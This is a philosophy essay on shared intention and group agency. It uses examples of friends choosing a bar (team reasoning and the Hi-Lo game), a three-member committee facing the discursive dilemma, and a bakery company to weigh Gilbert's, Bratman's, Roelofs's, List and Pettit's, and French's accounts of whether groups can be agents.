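Blomberg raises a different problem for this answer. An account of shared intention is supposed to explain what it is to be participants in something people do together, so it shouldn't use the word "participants" to describe what they intend. For a walk, he suggests borrowing one of Bratman's neutral descriptions, which would fit even two strangers walking side by side. One could probably describe tennis neutrally too, as two people hitting a ball back and forth according to certain rules. Blomberg also suggests that Gilbert could use "as a body" twice, so that people intend as a body to walk as a body. For tennis, that would bring back the problem of a player with no opponent.

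### What a pair could intend

If a composite of Andrea and Heinrich can have intentions at all, it could therefore intend to get the table upstairs, get the dishes clean, or reach the bridge by six. Whether it could intend to *walk* there depends partly on how we use the word "walk". People say that an army marches, but Stoutland would presumably say that only the soldiers do.

Winking is a clearer example. Suppose Andrea and Heinrich are burglars who plan for Heinrich to wink when the guard leaves. The pair can't wink. At most, it can intend *that* Heinrich wink as a means of giving the signal, which the pair can do. Larger organisations constantly act through representatives in this way. A university has no mouth, but Stoutland says that it speaks when its president speaks for it.

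Stoutland would object to the phrase "intend that". He thinks agents can only intend *to do* things, so nobody can intend that you buy them dinner, only to do something that might get you to buy it. Following the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, he takes "intending that" something happen to mean, roughly, intending to do whatever is necessary to make it happen. If so, the pair can intend that Heinrich wink only if the pair can do something about it, perhaps by Andrea nudging him if he forgets. But if one member's nudge to another counts as the pair's doing something, it is hard to see why the wink shouldn't. A defender could reply that the pair *does* the wink in the sense of bringing it about, though the wink is not the pair's own.

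None of this affects whether a composite can have intentions at all. An intention settles a question, guides later action and limits further plans, and none of these functions requires particular limbs. A person who can't use their legs can't intend to walk upstairs, but may intend as many other things as anyone else. Butterfill notes that researchers apply decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, to bacteria, businesses and countries, and that people readily ascribe mental states to things they know have no bodies. This makes a human shape look like an arbitrary requirement, though it doesn't prove that a business intends anything.

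The ability condition raises a more serious difficulty, about belief rather than shape. Smith thinks an intention needs a web of other attitudes, which would include the belief that the intended act is possible. Andrea and Heinrich each believe that they can carry the table together. But if the composite is to intend to carry it, it presumably needs its own belief that it can, and an agreement to move a table doesn't obviously supply one. Gilbert thinks people can also jointly commit to *believing* something as a body, so perhaps Andrea and Heinrich could supply the missing belief that way. They would then have to do the same for other beliefs the intention depends on, such as one about the width of the stairs.

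## Friends choose between a pub and a wine bar: is one intention enough for an agent?

Andrea and Heinrich could go on agreeing what the pair is to believe until it had every belief its intention needs. But people don't normally choose their beliefs, least of all because a belief would be useful. Roelofs notes in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups* that some philosophers therefore think that what people adopt by agreement is only an "acceptance", not a belief. It is also hard to see where the list of beliefs to agree on would stop.

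Critics conclude that a pair with only one commitment has no intention at all, because an intention belongs to a web of beliefs, desires and other intentions. Two strangers who lift a pushchair onto a bus lack such a web, since they have one aim for a few seconds and no joint opinion about anything else. Friends who go out together every Friday have more of one, because they have habits, plans for next month, and views about where "we" like to go.

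### What else the group would need

Smith bases the objection on how the word "intention" gets its meaning. People understand it through everyday generalizations of this form:

If *s* intends that *p*, then *s* …

Something like "believes that *p* is possible" fills the gap. Other generalizations run in the opposite direction, from other states of mind to the intention. Smith thinks these generalizations together define intention. They concern individuals, so *s* stands for one subject at a time. Anyone who says that two people jointly have an intention, in the ordinary sense, has to let *s* stand for both of them. The same generalizations then imply that the two also jointly have beliefs and desires, interconnected in as complex a way as one person's.

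Smith uses this argument against Bratman's account, but it works differently against composite agents. A composite agent is one thing, so *s* can stand for it without any change to the rules. But a composite with a single commitment would make most of the generalizations false. It might not have to make them all true. Smith cites the philosopher David Lewis's account of such definitions, which allows something to satisfy a definition by coming close enough.

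Frederick Schmitt thinks an agent needs more than one intention. Popescu (2020), in *On Agency and Joint Action*, reports his view that an agent must have "beliefs on diverse topics", which two people moving a sofa don't have as a pair. Schmitt also thinks that joint action requires a joint agent. He concludes that, strictly speaking, people never move a sofa together, though it is convenient to say they do. This conclusion is odd enough to count against at least one of his premises.

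Popescu rejects the demand for diverse beliefs. She thinks a group can have just a few beliefs of its own if they rest on its members' many beliefs. The two movers each know that the sofa is too heavy for one person but light enough for two, so the pair may need little more than the belief that they have agreed to move it. She also describes a huge crowd demanding that a government resign. The crowd's demand is consistent even though some protesters think the government made good economic decisions and others think it made none. This is a reasonable account of how a group's few beliefs could be supported well enough. But if the members can hold the supporting beliefs on the group's behalf, a critic will ask why they can't hold the intention as well.

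Schmid, who requires a plural subject to have a mind, and the philosopher Bennett Helm both require more than a set of beliefs. For Helm, the members of a "plural agent" share both their ends and the cares that motivate those ends. A chess program pursues checkmate without caring about it. In a passage quoted in *Joint Action Lecture 05*, Helm complains that on Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts the group itself doesn't find its aim worthwhile. Friends could meet this standard over time. If the Friday group matters to all of them, then unlike strangers at a bus stop, they will be disappointed when an evening is cancelled and will expect the others to be disappointed too.

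Even so, meeting this standard might not produce a further agent. Schmid's plural subjects are just the people themselves, and Butterfill has classed Helm's plural agents as composite agents at one time and as plural subjects at another.

Rovane comes closer to saying that people can make an agent on purpose. In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?* (2017), she argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to rational unity, which means resolving conflicts within a body of beliefs and values, accepting what follows from them, and doing what they support all things considered. This commitment takes effort and will. People are not born with it but take it on for the sake of some project, which may span part of a life, one life or several lives.

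Her example is a philosophy department designing a PhD programme. If its members simply argue and vote, they can only tell a student who questions a requirement how the vote went. If they pool all their thoughts and work out what these together support, the department can give the student a reason.

The department's web thus comes from its members' thoughts, but each member's thinking is then divided. The thoughts that Andrea contributed as a member would belong to the department's point of view, and the rest would belong to an agent "somewhat smaller than human size". Rovane describes the smaller agents as existing alongside the department. Her group agent is made of thoughts and activities rather than agents, so it isn't clearly a composite agent. She allows a possible exception for a group that exists only to serve its members' own ends, as Rousseau imagined the state. Friends on an evening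 out look rather like such a group, but Rovane isn't certain that even Rousseau's state would be an agent.

### Where to meet when nobody can call

A theory called team reasoning offers a less demanding way to give a group some attitudes. Suppose Andrea and Heinrich have arranged to meet at eight, have forgotten to say where, and can't reach each other. They might meet at the wine bar or at the pub. Both much prefer the wine bar, but neither wants to sit anywhere alone. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each of them:

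| | Heinrich goes to the wine bar | Heinrich goes to the pub |
|---|---|---|
| **Andrea goes to the wine bar** | 10 each | 0 each |
| **Andrea goes to the pub** | 0 each | 1 each |

Game theorists call this Hi-Lo. Obviously both friends should go to the wine bar, but it is surprisingly hard to derive this from what is best for each person separately. If both go there, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning each is making the best choice given what the other does. But both going to the pub is also a Nash equilibrium, since a friend who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1.

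If Andrea thinks Heinrich will go to the wine bar with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 10*p* from going there and 1 − *p* from going to the pub. She should therefore choose the wine bar if *p* is greater than 1/11, which takes very little confidence. But Heinrich's choice depends in the same way on what he expects her to do, and the payoffs in the table are consistent with each firmly expecting the other to go to the pub.

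Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach suggest that people solve such problems by reasoning as members of a team. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, describe this as asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Andrea's reasoning then goes like this:

1. Heinrich and I are a team, and the team likes some outcomes better than others.
2. Of the four combinations of choices, the one the team likes best is that we both go to the wine bar.
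3. My part in that combination is to go to the wine bar, so I will go there.

If Heinrich ascribes the same preferences to the team and reasons in the same way, they meet.

Team reasoning can also lead people to do things that reasoning separately would rule out. Gold and Sugden imagine two people fishing the same waters over two seasons. If both take a moderate catch now, each ends up with 3, and if both take a large one, each ends up with 2. If only one takes a large catch, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better with a large catch whatever the other does. But a team that wants the largest total will rank two moderate catches first, because they total 6, so anyone reasoning as a member of the team will take a moderate catch.

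Gold and Sugden use team reasoning to explain shared intention. Deliberation normally ends in an intention, so they count an intention as collective when it comes from deliberating as a team. They think accounts that ignore the reasoning behind an intention count too many cases as shared intention. For example, suppose two people want the same resource, and everyone knows that one always demands all of it and the other always backs down. Their intentions fit together, and both know this, so they seem to satisfy the core of Bratman's account although they aren't cooperating. Bratman also requires some readiness to help, which would exclude this case. Gold and Sugden reply that his further conditions assume an understanding of cooperation that his account was supposed to provide.

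However, by reasoning as a team member, Andrea forms an ordinary intention to go to the wine bar herself. Butterfill, in the lecture notes *From Team Reasoning to Shared Intention*, calls the view that such reasoning makes an intention shared "easy to understand but difficult to justify". Roth writes in *Team Reasoning and Shared Intention* that an intention to act with others requires some belief or presumption about them. So Andrea can't entirely avoid the question of what Heinrich will do.

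Team reasoning also requires little shared history. In *Lecture 08*, Butterfill (2022) quotes Sugden as saying that the members of a team need not agree to anything, as long as they are confident that all of them will reason from the same team preferences. Strangers could therefore be a team for a single round of Hi-Lo, or while they lift a pushchair together. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, who also builds an account of shared intention on team reasoning, follows Bacharach in treating identification with a group as involuntary. If this is right, friends can't form a team simply by deciding to, but they can decide to spend every Friday together and let the identification develop.

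### When everyone prefers the wine bar and the group goes to the pub

Sugden sees no inconsistency in a group acting on an objective that ranks pubs above wine bars even though all its members prefer wine bars. He calls this possibility *autonomy*. Butterfill thinks a theory of composite agents must explain how autonomous ones are possible, because we learn little about shared intention from other cases, such as people whose interests happen to coincide.

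Suppose Andrea, Heinrich and their friends began as a pub quiz team. The quiz ended years ago, and all of them now prefer the wine bar and know that the others do too. Each friend would get 10 from an evening there and only 1 from an evening at the pub. But they still think of the group as one that likes pubs, so when they ask what the group should do, they all rank meeting at the pub first, and each of them goes there.

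The friends are a better example of a group differing from its members than Gilbert's hikers, who had both secretly given up on the summit, because the friends do turn up at the pub, whereas nothing was leading the hikers to the top any more.

A sceptic can say that the numbers are wrong. The friends prefer the drinks at the wine bar, but they care even more about keeping up a tradition, so they are each doing what they most want. This will often be true of real friends. A defender can answer that the tradition consists in doing what the group likes, so the sceptic still needs the group's preference to explain what the friends want. But the sceptic's explanation requires only that the friends *believe* the group has a preference.

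Bacharach doesn't allow autonomy of this kind. On his view, roughly, whatever is better for every member is better for the team, so this team must prefer the wine bar. Butterfill's notes *The Autonomy Dilemma (Objection to Pacherie)* set out a dilemma. If the group's preferences depend entirely on its members', the group isn't genuinely distinct from them. If its preferences don't depend entirely on theirs, somebody has to maintain preferences that no member has, and it isn't clear why anyone would bother.

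The first half of this dilemma is too hasty. Suppose that Andrea likes the wine bar best, then the pub, then the cinema, and that Heinrich has the opposite order. They might settle on a joint ranking that puts the pub first. Neither of them has this ranking individually, though it depends entirely on their own rankings and breaks none of Bacharach's rules. The second half is more serious. Friends may keep ranking the pub first out of affection for the group, but affection fades, and if the group is a quiz team that no longer does quizzes, they have little reason to refuse a better evening.

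### Is it too easy to be an agent?

Butterfill offers a way to get from a team to a composite agent. Decision theory links preferences to choices through a set of axioms. On one understanding of preferences, anything whose behaviour fits the axioms in the right way has them, and the theory doesn't specify what kind of thing that must be. If the friends all ascribe the same well-behaved preferences to the group and choose their actions accordingly, the group's behaviour will fit the axioms. On this view, the group is then an agent that literally has preferences, which need not be those of any member.

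An obvious objection is that this counts too many things as agents. Butterfill's notes *Aggregate Subjects* apply the same reasoning to a nematode worm and even to a doll called Puppe. If a family attributes preferences to Puppe and consistently acts on them, then by the standards of decision theory she has preferences too. The notes concede that she may be only a pretend agent, but point out that her decisions can make a real difference to the family's life. Someone who thinks that Puppe wants nothing will conclude that fitting the axioms isn't enough to make something an agent.

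For a group of friends, though, fitting the axioms is quite demanding:

- **Completeness:** the group must have a ranking of any two options, including ones that nobody has ever discussed.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes the pub at least as much as the wine bar, and the wine bar at least as much as the cinema, it must like the pub at least as much as the cinema.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers the pub to the wine bar and the wine bar to staying at home, there must be some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between the wine bar for certain and a gamble that gives the pub with probability *p* and otherwise an evening at home.
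- **Independence:** roughly, if it prefers the pub to the wine bar, it must still prefer the pub when each is combined, with the same probability, with some third outcome.

No group of friends has ever settled on that *p*. *The Autonomy Dilemma* adds that the friends must agree on when each of them is acting for the group and not just for themselves, and that any attempt by one of them to change the group's preferences must succeed. This seems to require someone like a head of department who can announce what the group prefers.

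Individuals don't reliably meet the standard either. On the strict view that Butterfill's notes adopt, someone whose choices violate the axioms has no preferences at all, rather than irrational ones. That would exclude many people. But a standard loose enough to include Andrea on a normal day would probably also include Puppe, at least if the family was careful.

Sugden himself would not accept the step from axioms to agents. He thinks a person's preferences are whatever that person takes to be reasons for choosing, all things considered. This view excludes Puppe, who doesn't take anything to be a reason. It's unclear whether it includes the group, because the friends, rather than the group, seem to treat the group's liking for pubs as a reason.

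*Aggregate Subjects* also acknowledges that this would explain how a composite could have preferences and make decisions, but not how it could have intentions. A preference for pubs doesn't settle where to go next Friday or rule out other plans for that evening. The friends could supply some of what is missing by booking a table for next Friday, no longer reconsidering, and turning down invitations that clash. Something would then be playing the role of an intention, though the critic will say that it is each friend's own intention to be there.

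### Groups that are almost agents

Roelofs takes a middle position, on which people can jointly believe and desire things without forming an agent. The account starts from a familiar connection between three states of mind. Someone who wants a result, and believes that a certain action will bring it about, will tend to form an intention to do it. Roelofs applies this to several people together. Roughly, friends jointly desire something if:

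1. each of them desires it, and
2. they tend to form a joint intention to do whatever they jointly believe will bring it about, when none of them can do it alone.

Joint belief has a matching definition. Each definition mentions the other, but Roelofs thinks this is no more of a problem than in the individual case, where people also understand belief and desire partly through each other.

People can all want the same thing and still fail to act together. Roelofs describes five friends who each wish that they would all go out to a bar. None of them knows that the others want this too, so nobody suggests it and they all stay at home. Even if they knew, they might be unable to agree on a plan, or each might be unwilling to help organise the evening and hope that somebody else will. Roelofs calls whatever prevents these failures "corporality". It includes open communication, an ability to coordinate,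 and enough motivation for people to do their parts. A village of a hundred people who talk regularly and care about each other might have a good deal of it.

Roelofs calls a group with a lot of corporality and a lot of agreement "quasi-agential". It resembles an agent because its members tend to do together what their joint beliefs and desires support. But its joint beliefs may contradict each other without anything prompting the members to resolve the contradictions, and it has no view on questions that divide them. Counting majority opinions as joint ones would give the group more views but would also make contradictions more likely, and a committee has to resolve those by other means.

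This seems the right description of most groups of friends, and it partly answers Smith's objection. The friends have a web of joint attitudes that they didn't have to adopt one by one, because it consists largely of what they all think and want anyway. For the same reason, it can't include a preference that none of them has. Friends who all prefer the wine bar don't jointly prefer the pub, so Sugden's example falls outside Roelofs's middle category. If the group does prefer the pub, it must be an agent in the full sense, and most groups of friends don't seem organised enough for that.

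### Living out a theory

The friends might still make themselves into an agent by behaving as if they already were one. Butterfill (2025) argues that people can sometimes make a theory of shared intention true of themselves by living it out. Unlike a theory of how dough rises, a theory about people's own minds can serve as an ideal that they try to live up to.

Butterfill's example is the norm that it is a mistake to have several intentions at once if it would be a mistake to have one big intention that combined them all. Philosophers disagree about whether this norm is right. But one group of people might check their plans against it and criticise each other for falling short, while another might consider it carefully and decide to ignore it. To understand how either group thinks, we have to take into account the group's own view of the norm.

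Butterfill then applies the idea to two people who have been reading philosophy and have a pile of dishes to wash. They could regard themselves as joint subjects of one intention to wash up, ascribe preferences to a composite agent and do their parts in satisfying them, or write down the intentions on Bratman's list and adopt them. Whichever approach they choose will influence what they think and do, and with practice they will hardly need to think about it. Butterfill concludes that it is reasonable to accept that the theory they follow could be true of them, unless there is an overriding reason not to, such as incoherence, ignorance or the theory having no effect on them. If so, no single theory covers every case of shared intention.

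Other philosophers may reply that following the recipe for a composite agent produces only people who *think* they are parts of one. Butterfill answers that these philosophers would then need to say what a theory of shared intention should explain, without already assuming one of the theories. This is a fair challenge about shared intention, but it doesn't address whether a further agent exists. A family that leaves out food every year for an ancestor's ghost is also living out a theory, which affects what they cook and when they eat but doesn't produce a ghost. Butterfill would presumably say that the family's ignorance is an overriding reason to reject their theory, and he accepts that his argument doesn't show that there are any composite agents.

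The friends' case is better than the family's in that a group agent's existence, unlike a ghost's, would depend on what its members do. If being an agent is a matter of how something behaves, believing in the group agent could therefore help to create it, though the belief may not be necessary. Butterfill's notes *Team Reasoning and Aggregate Agents* contrast groups that exist because their members think they do with teams, whose members only have to reason from the team's preferences and needn't ascribe any states of mind to it.

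A group's behaviour also doesn't always show whether its members believe in it. Suppose the friends have all privately stopped thinking that the group likes pubs. Each may still go to the pub on Friday, because each expects the others to be there and prefers an evening with friends in the pub to an evening alone in the wine bar. In the Hi-Lo table, they are stuck in the equilibrium that is worth 1 to each of them. To an observer, they look just like friends who are acting on the group's preference. Someone could reveal the difference by suggesting the wine bar. Friends who were only stuck would accept with relief, while friends who were acting on the group's preference would reply that the group doesn't like wine bars.

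## A three-member committee: keeping a group's judgments consistent

Friends can leave a contradiction in their joint opinions alone, but a committee that spends other people's money has to sort it out. Suppose a rambling club has a committee of three, made up of Andrea, Heinrich and their neighbour Mona, and a footbridge on the club's favourite path looks unsafe. All three agree that the club should pay for a repair if the bridge is dangerous and the club can afford it, and not otherwise. They take a majority vote on each question:

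| | Is the bridge dangerous? | Can the club afford the repair? | Should the club pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea | Yes | No | No |
| Heinrich | No | Yes | No |
| Mona | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority answers together break the rule that everyone accepts. This can happen because a different pair of members forms the majority on each premise, and only Mona belongs to both pairs.

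Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Pettit saw that it could affect almost any group that reasons together, and calls it the *discursive dilemma*. List and Pettit (2002) give a more extreme example in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each premise has a two-to-one majority.

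The votes can take place months apart. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting any other spending. It may then be unable to carry out all three policies, even though a majority supported each one.

### What the theorem rules out

A cleverer voting rule might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit prove that no rule of a very broad kind will work. They want the group's judgments to be *complete* (for every claim on the agenda, the group accepts either the claim or its denial), *consistent* (it never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (it accepts any claim on the agenda that follows from others it accepts). They assume that each member's own judgments already meet this standard. They then place three conditions on the procedure:

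- **Universal domain:** it must work for every possible combination of members' judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it must give the same result if members swap their sets of judgments, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** it must treat all claims alike. The group's judgment on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two logically independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. No procedure for such a group can satisfy all of these requirements.

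The footbridge votes are enough to prove this for a committee of three. *P* stands for "the bridge is dangerous" and *Q* for "the club can afford the repair".

1. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the committee accepts a claim depends only on how many members accept it.
2. Exactly two members accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two accept "not both *P* and *Q*". So the committee must accept all three claims or none of them.
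3. If it accepts all three, it must also accept "*P* and *Q*", which follows from the first two and contradicts the third.
4. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", since it hasn't accepted the denial. But *P* follows from "*P* and *Q*", and the committee hasn't accepted *P*.

We can extend the proof to larger odd-numbered committees by adding people in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims in step 2. If the number of members is even, they might split equally over "*P* and *Q*", and the committee would then have to accept both that claim and its denial, or neither.

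The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so the theorem also rules out two-thirds rules, unanimity, and even siding with the minority. It shows that every procedure of this kind fails for some combination of members' views, not that groups often contradict themselves. List and Pettit acknowledge that systematicity is the most controversial of their three conditions on procedures.

### Ways out

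Every way to keep the group's judgments consistent gives something up. The committee could hope that discussion will align its members' views enough to make majority voting safe. An odd-numbered group can safely vote by majority if its members can stand in a row so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it is to one side of everyone who rejects it. The result will then always match the views of the person in the middle, who is consistent. Andrea, Heinrich and Mona can't form such a row. Mona alone accepts "*P* and *Q*", so she would have to stand at one end, but she would also have to stand between the other two.

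They could instead let one member decide everything, which gives up anonymity. Or they could give up completeness and accept a claim only if more than two-thirds of the members support it. With three yes-or-no questions, this prevents contradictions, because fewer than a third of the members reject each accepted claim, so at least one member must accept them all. But in a committee of three, more than two-thirds means all three members, and these three don't all agree on any claim, so the committee would accept none.

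The *premise-based procedure* gives up systematicity. The members vote on the two premises and then accept whatever follows, without voting on the conclusion. The same three people would get these results:

| Procedure | Dangerous? | Affordable? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | Yes | Yes | No |
| Andrea decides | Yes | No | No |
| Unanimity | No view | No view | No view |
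| Majority vote on the premises only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the last procedure, the committee decides to pay for the repair, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. The workers would decide to buy the guard even though none of them was in favour, so their group would be autonomous in the way the friends at the pub were supposed to be.

List and Pettit point out that people may not agree on which claims are the premises. Andrea might be surer that the club shouldn't pay than she is about the state of the bridge, and want the committee to reason backwards from that conclusion. A *straw-vote procedure*, which Pettit and List discuss in later work, allows for this. The members take a provisional vote on everything, check the results for contradictions, and discuss which result to give up. They might decide that the club can't afford the repair after all. People do much the same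 when they notice a contradiction in their own beliefs. But Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, remarks that a group that regularly revises its earlier decisions to suit its latest vote was never really committed to them.

### Building a centre of attitudes

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit argues that any group that declares purposes must impose "the discipline of reason" on itself as a group, not just on each of its members. A party that contradicted itself would be ridiculed and could hardly claim to be serious about its aims.

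In a 2006 article, Pettit and David Schweikard connect this with joint action. People can act jointly for almost any purpose, such as getting a table upstairs. On their view, people form a group agent when they act jointly to create a centre of attitudes and action that stays consistent. So if Andrea, Heinrich and Mona form a group agent, they do it by setting up a way to form judgments in the committee's name, correcting those judgments when they clash, and acting on them. Repairing a bridge together isn't enough. Pettit and Schweikard's model of joint action is largely reductive, so the three don't already have to be a group agent to do this.

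Forming an agent by a single joint commitment is much quicker, since Andrea and Heinrich needed only a few words at the sink. But those words gave the pair just one aim, whereas the committee's procedure can produce judgments about questions nobody had thought of when the committee began. The procedure also gives the committee a way to change its mind, which a composite at the sink would have lacked. The committee can use it in June to reverse a decision it made in May.

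The procedure doesn't give Andrea a reason to go along with a decision she voted against. If the committee relies only on each member's intention that they keep its judgments consistent, Andrea can drop hers, and the others may have no complaint unless she promised them something. A joint commitment would give her a reason, because she couldn't release herself from it.

People can combine the two. The members might jointly commit to doing whatever their votes on the premises support, rather than to repairing this bridge. That single commitment would then cover any number of later decisions, including ones the members would have refused to agree to directly.

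### From a different view to a different mind

The committee judges that the club should pay, though most of its members don't. Pettit thinks gaps like this vividly illustrate that a group can be a subject distinct from its members. But a gap alone is weak evidence of a mind. Suppose the three members estimate the length of the bridge at 10, 12 and 17 metres and write down the average, 13. None of them believes that the bridge is 13 metres long, but that is no reason to think a fourth mind does.

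A gap may also come from tactics. Under the premise-based procedure, Heinrich can block the repair by pretending to think the club can't afford it. The committee will then record in its minutes that the club can't afford the repair, although two of the three members believe it can. Heinrich's wish to stop the repair completely explains this gap.

The first table is the best counterexample. No member accepts the combination of yes, yes and no, so the majority position as a whole differs from every member's. If anything, this difference is evidence against a group mind, because it shows that nothing keeps the committee's answers consistent.

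Roth's reading of Pettit makes the argument stronger by taking the main evidence for a group mind to be that the group behaves rationally over time, forming judgments that fit its evidence and acting on them. The gap between the group's views and its members' views serves only to answer the objection that the group's views merely summarise its members' views, so that counting the group as a further thinker counts the same thoughts twice. The premise-based committee refutes that objection, since "the committee thinks the club should pay" can't be short for "most of its members think so". But the group's views could still depend on its members' views in a more complicated way, and in this case they obviously do, because anyone who knows the procedure and the votes on the premises can work out what the committee will decide.

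### Do the members' intentions explain everything?

According to an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if each member intends to keep the group rational, the gap between the group's judgments and its members' appears only because the table leaves out some of the members' attitudes. If the table had a fourth column headed "Should we do whatever our votes on the premises support?", all three members would answer yes. Andrea thinks the repair is a waste of money, but she knew how the procedure worked when she voted, and she thinks the committee should go ahead now that the votes are in. The three members' attitudes seem to explain the decision without any further mind.

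Roth responds by asking in what sense group minds might be indispensable. They might be indispensable for *explanation*, if the best theory of some social events couldn't do without them. This argument doesn't require the members to be reasonable, since a social scientist can explain a rational group by the behaviour of muddled people. But the theory would have to be much better than its rivals, and Roth doubts that any such theory exists. A well-established theory in physics may have no serious competitor, but many social scientists explain what groups do entirely through individuals.

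Group rationality might instead be indispensable in *practice*, because people who want a committee to achieve anything have to keep it consistent. Roth asks who is supposed to see this necessity. If it is the committee, the argument assumes the mind it was meant to establish. If it is Andrea, it must be reasonable for her to accept the repair even though she judges that the club shouldn't pay. She may have a good reason, such as wanting the committee to be consistent, but then we are back to the fourth column, and the gap between her mind and the committee's has shrunk.

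Roth thinks this weakens Pettit and Schweikard's position in particular, because they say that members set up group agents through their own intentions. The problem is awkward for anyone who thinks people can make an agent on purpose, because the more clearly the members mean to create one, the better their own intentions explain what it does.

Still, the gap remains. Andrea's intention to accept the result isn't an intention to repair the bridge, and until the votes are in, she doesn't know what she will have to accept. Pettit also argues that members' intentions to carry out a decision are effects of the decision, so the decision can't consist in them. That seems right about Heinrich's intention, as treasurer, to write a cheque for the repair, but it doesn't apply to his intention to follow the procedure, which he had before anyone voted.

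### Who writes the cheque?

Pettit holds that it is always up to an individual whether to act in the group's name or in their own. Roth objects that the group then couldn't intend anything, since an intention is supposed to settle what to do. If Heinrich asks himself whether to write the cheque, the committee's decision hasn't settled the question.

One reply is that somebody else will pay if Heinrich refuses. But few groups have spare people for every job, and someone would have to find the replacement on the committee's behalf, which raises the same problem. Another reply is that the committee needs only to *predict* that Heinrich will pay. Roth answers with an example in which a department decides its chair should reconsider a hiring decision. The person who is supposed to tell the chair forgets, and no one else does it. The department seems to have failed to follow through, but on the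 prediction view it has only made a bad forecast. An agent whose plan is failing tries something else instead of just changing its forecast.

Roth's own suggestion extends his account of the birthday dinner, in which one friend acts directly on the other's decision. Heinrich would treat the committee's decision as he treats his own earlier decisions, and write the cheque without deciding again. He could still reconsider if, for example, the bridge had collapsed overnight. Roth thinks the practical argument for group minds might have some force for someone who takes part in a group in this way. But he only sketches the idea, and says he isn't yet convinced that group minds exist.

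If Heinrich acts this way, the committee's decision plays much the same role as an individual's intention. But as with the dishes, a critic can say that the decision guides him only because he remembers the meeting and respects the result.

Pettit can grant that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, he and List argue that the dependence is so complex that people have little chance of predicting a group, or arguing with it, by thinking about its members one at a time. They conclude that group agents are agents in their own right, not fictions. This argument isn't very persuasive for a committee of three. A club member who wants to stop the repair could send the committee a higher cost estimate, but ringing Heinrich could work just as well, because one changed vote on whether the club can afford the repair would reverse the decision.

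## A company: goals that outlast the founders' agreement

A committee of three is small enough that anyone can find out what it will do by asking its members. Suppose instead that Andrea and Heinrich set up a company to run a bakery. They hire four bakers and a driver, who take the jobs for the wages and don't care how the bakery does. In its second year, the company signs a ten-year contract to deliver bread to the local hospital every morning. A year later, Andrea and Heinrich sell their shares and resign as directors. By the eighth year, everyone else who worked there when the company signed the contract has left too, but the company still delivers the bread every morning.

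At the start, it is obvious who intends that the hospital should have its bread. In the eighth year it is much less obvious.

### Registering the company

When Andrea and Heinrich fill in the forms, the only intentions involved are theirs. In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) applies the bootstrapping worry to Pettit's theory, on which people become a group agent by starting to reason as a group. As with the committee, the answer is that the founders can adopt the company's rules together, in Bratman's sense, before there is any group agent.

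The founders also rely on the existing practice of having companies. Stoutland points out that their declaration would achieve nothing without it. He contrasts companies with people who nail up a board together, who are a "we" only until the job is done. A temporary group can become a lasting one, as when four musicians who happen to play together set themselves up as the Toledo Quartet, which could outlast all four of them.

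Registration creates a legal person, which can own an oven, owe money and sue, but it doesn't necessarily create an agent. Some firms register companies in bulk and sell them later to customers who need one quickly. Until it is sold, such a company has a name, a number and a director, but it isn't trying to do anything. Conversely, a rambling club can spend thirty years keeping footpaths open without registering.

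Courts aren't much help in deciding which companies are agents. According to the law article *Do Corporations Have Religious Beliefs?*, the US Supreme Court has heard cases on corporate personhood for two hundred years without endorsing a philosophically defensible theory of the corporation. The article argues that corporations do have religious beliefs, because they are persons in their own right, but that this is, if anything, a reason not to give them extensive constitutional rights.

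### How Andrea's order becomes the company's order

According to the philosopher Peter French, who began writing about this in the 1970s, a corporation's *internal decision structure* makes Andrea's order for a tonne of flour the bakery's and not hers. This structure consists of a chart of the positions in the company and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's. If Andrea orders the flour as purchasing director and in line with company policy, then on French's view the company has bought it intentionally and can be morally responsible for doing so.

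Critics reply that companies don't make decisions the way their organization charts show, and this is surely true of many workplaces. Perhaps the night baker chooses the flour and Andrea signs whatever he gives her. But that is a reason to study how the bakery actually decides, and an informal structure may give a company intentions as well as an official one does.

Thomas Hobbes had a similar idea in the seventeenth century. As Pettit (2023) explains in *Five elements of group agency*, Hobbes thought that the merchants in a company could form an agent by choosing a spokesperson, letting that person decide the company's aims and beliefs, and carrying out the tasks they are given. By going along with this, the members *authorise* the spokesperson. If Andrea, as the bakery's authorised spokesperson, announces that it is going to give up rye bread, her announcement makes that the bakery's plan,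 as long as the staff go along with her. A journalist who writes the same thing is only reporting the plan and could be wrong about it.

Pettit builds on this in his own account of what a group agent needs:

1. **Flexible pursuit of goals.** The group can pursue its goals in varied circumstances, guided by how it represents those circumstances.
2. **Acquiescence.** Its members knowingly play the parts it requires of them, and let others play theirs.
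3. **An authorised voice.** Something the members accept as speaking for the group settles what the group aims at and believes.
4. **A constructed voice.** This need not be any one person's voice. The members can create it through a procedure.
5. **Commitment.** The group can bind itself to what that voice declares, and keep its word.

A sunflower that follows the sun fails the first test because it copes with only one kind of change. Pettit contrasts it with a simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright on a table, whatever their size or position. People on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but they also fail the test, because nothing about the chain as a group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft. The bakery does have ways of deciding what to do when the oven breaks, and would still have them if different people worked there.

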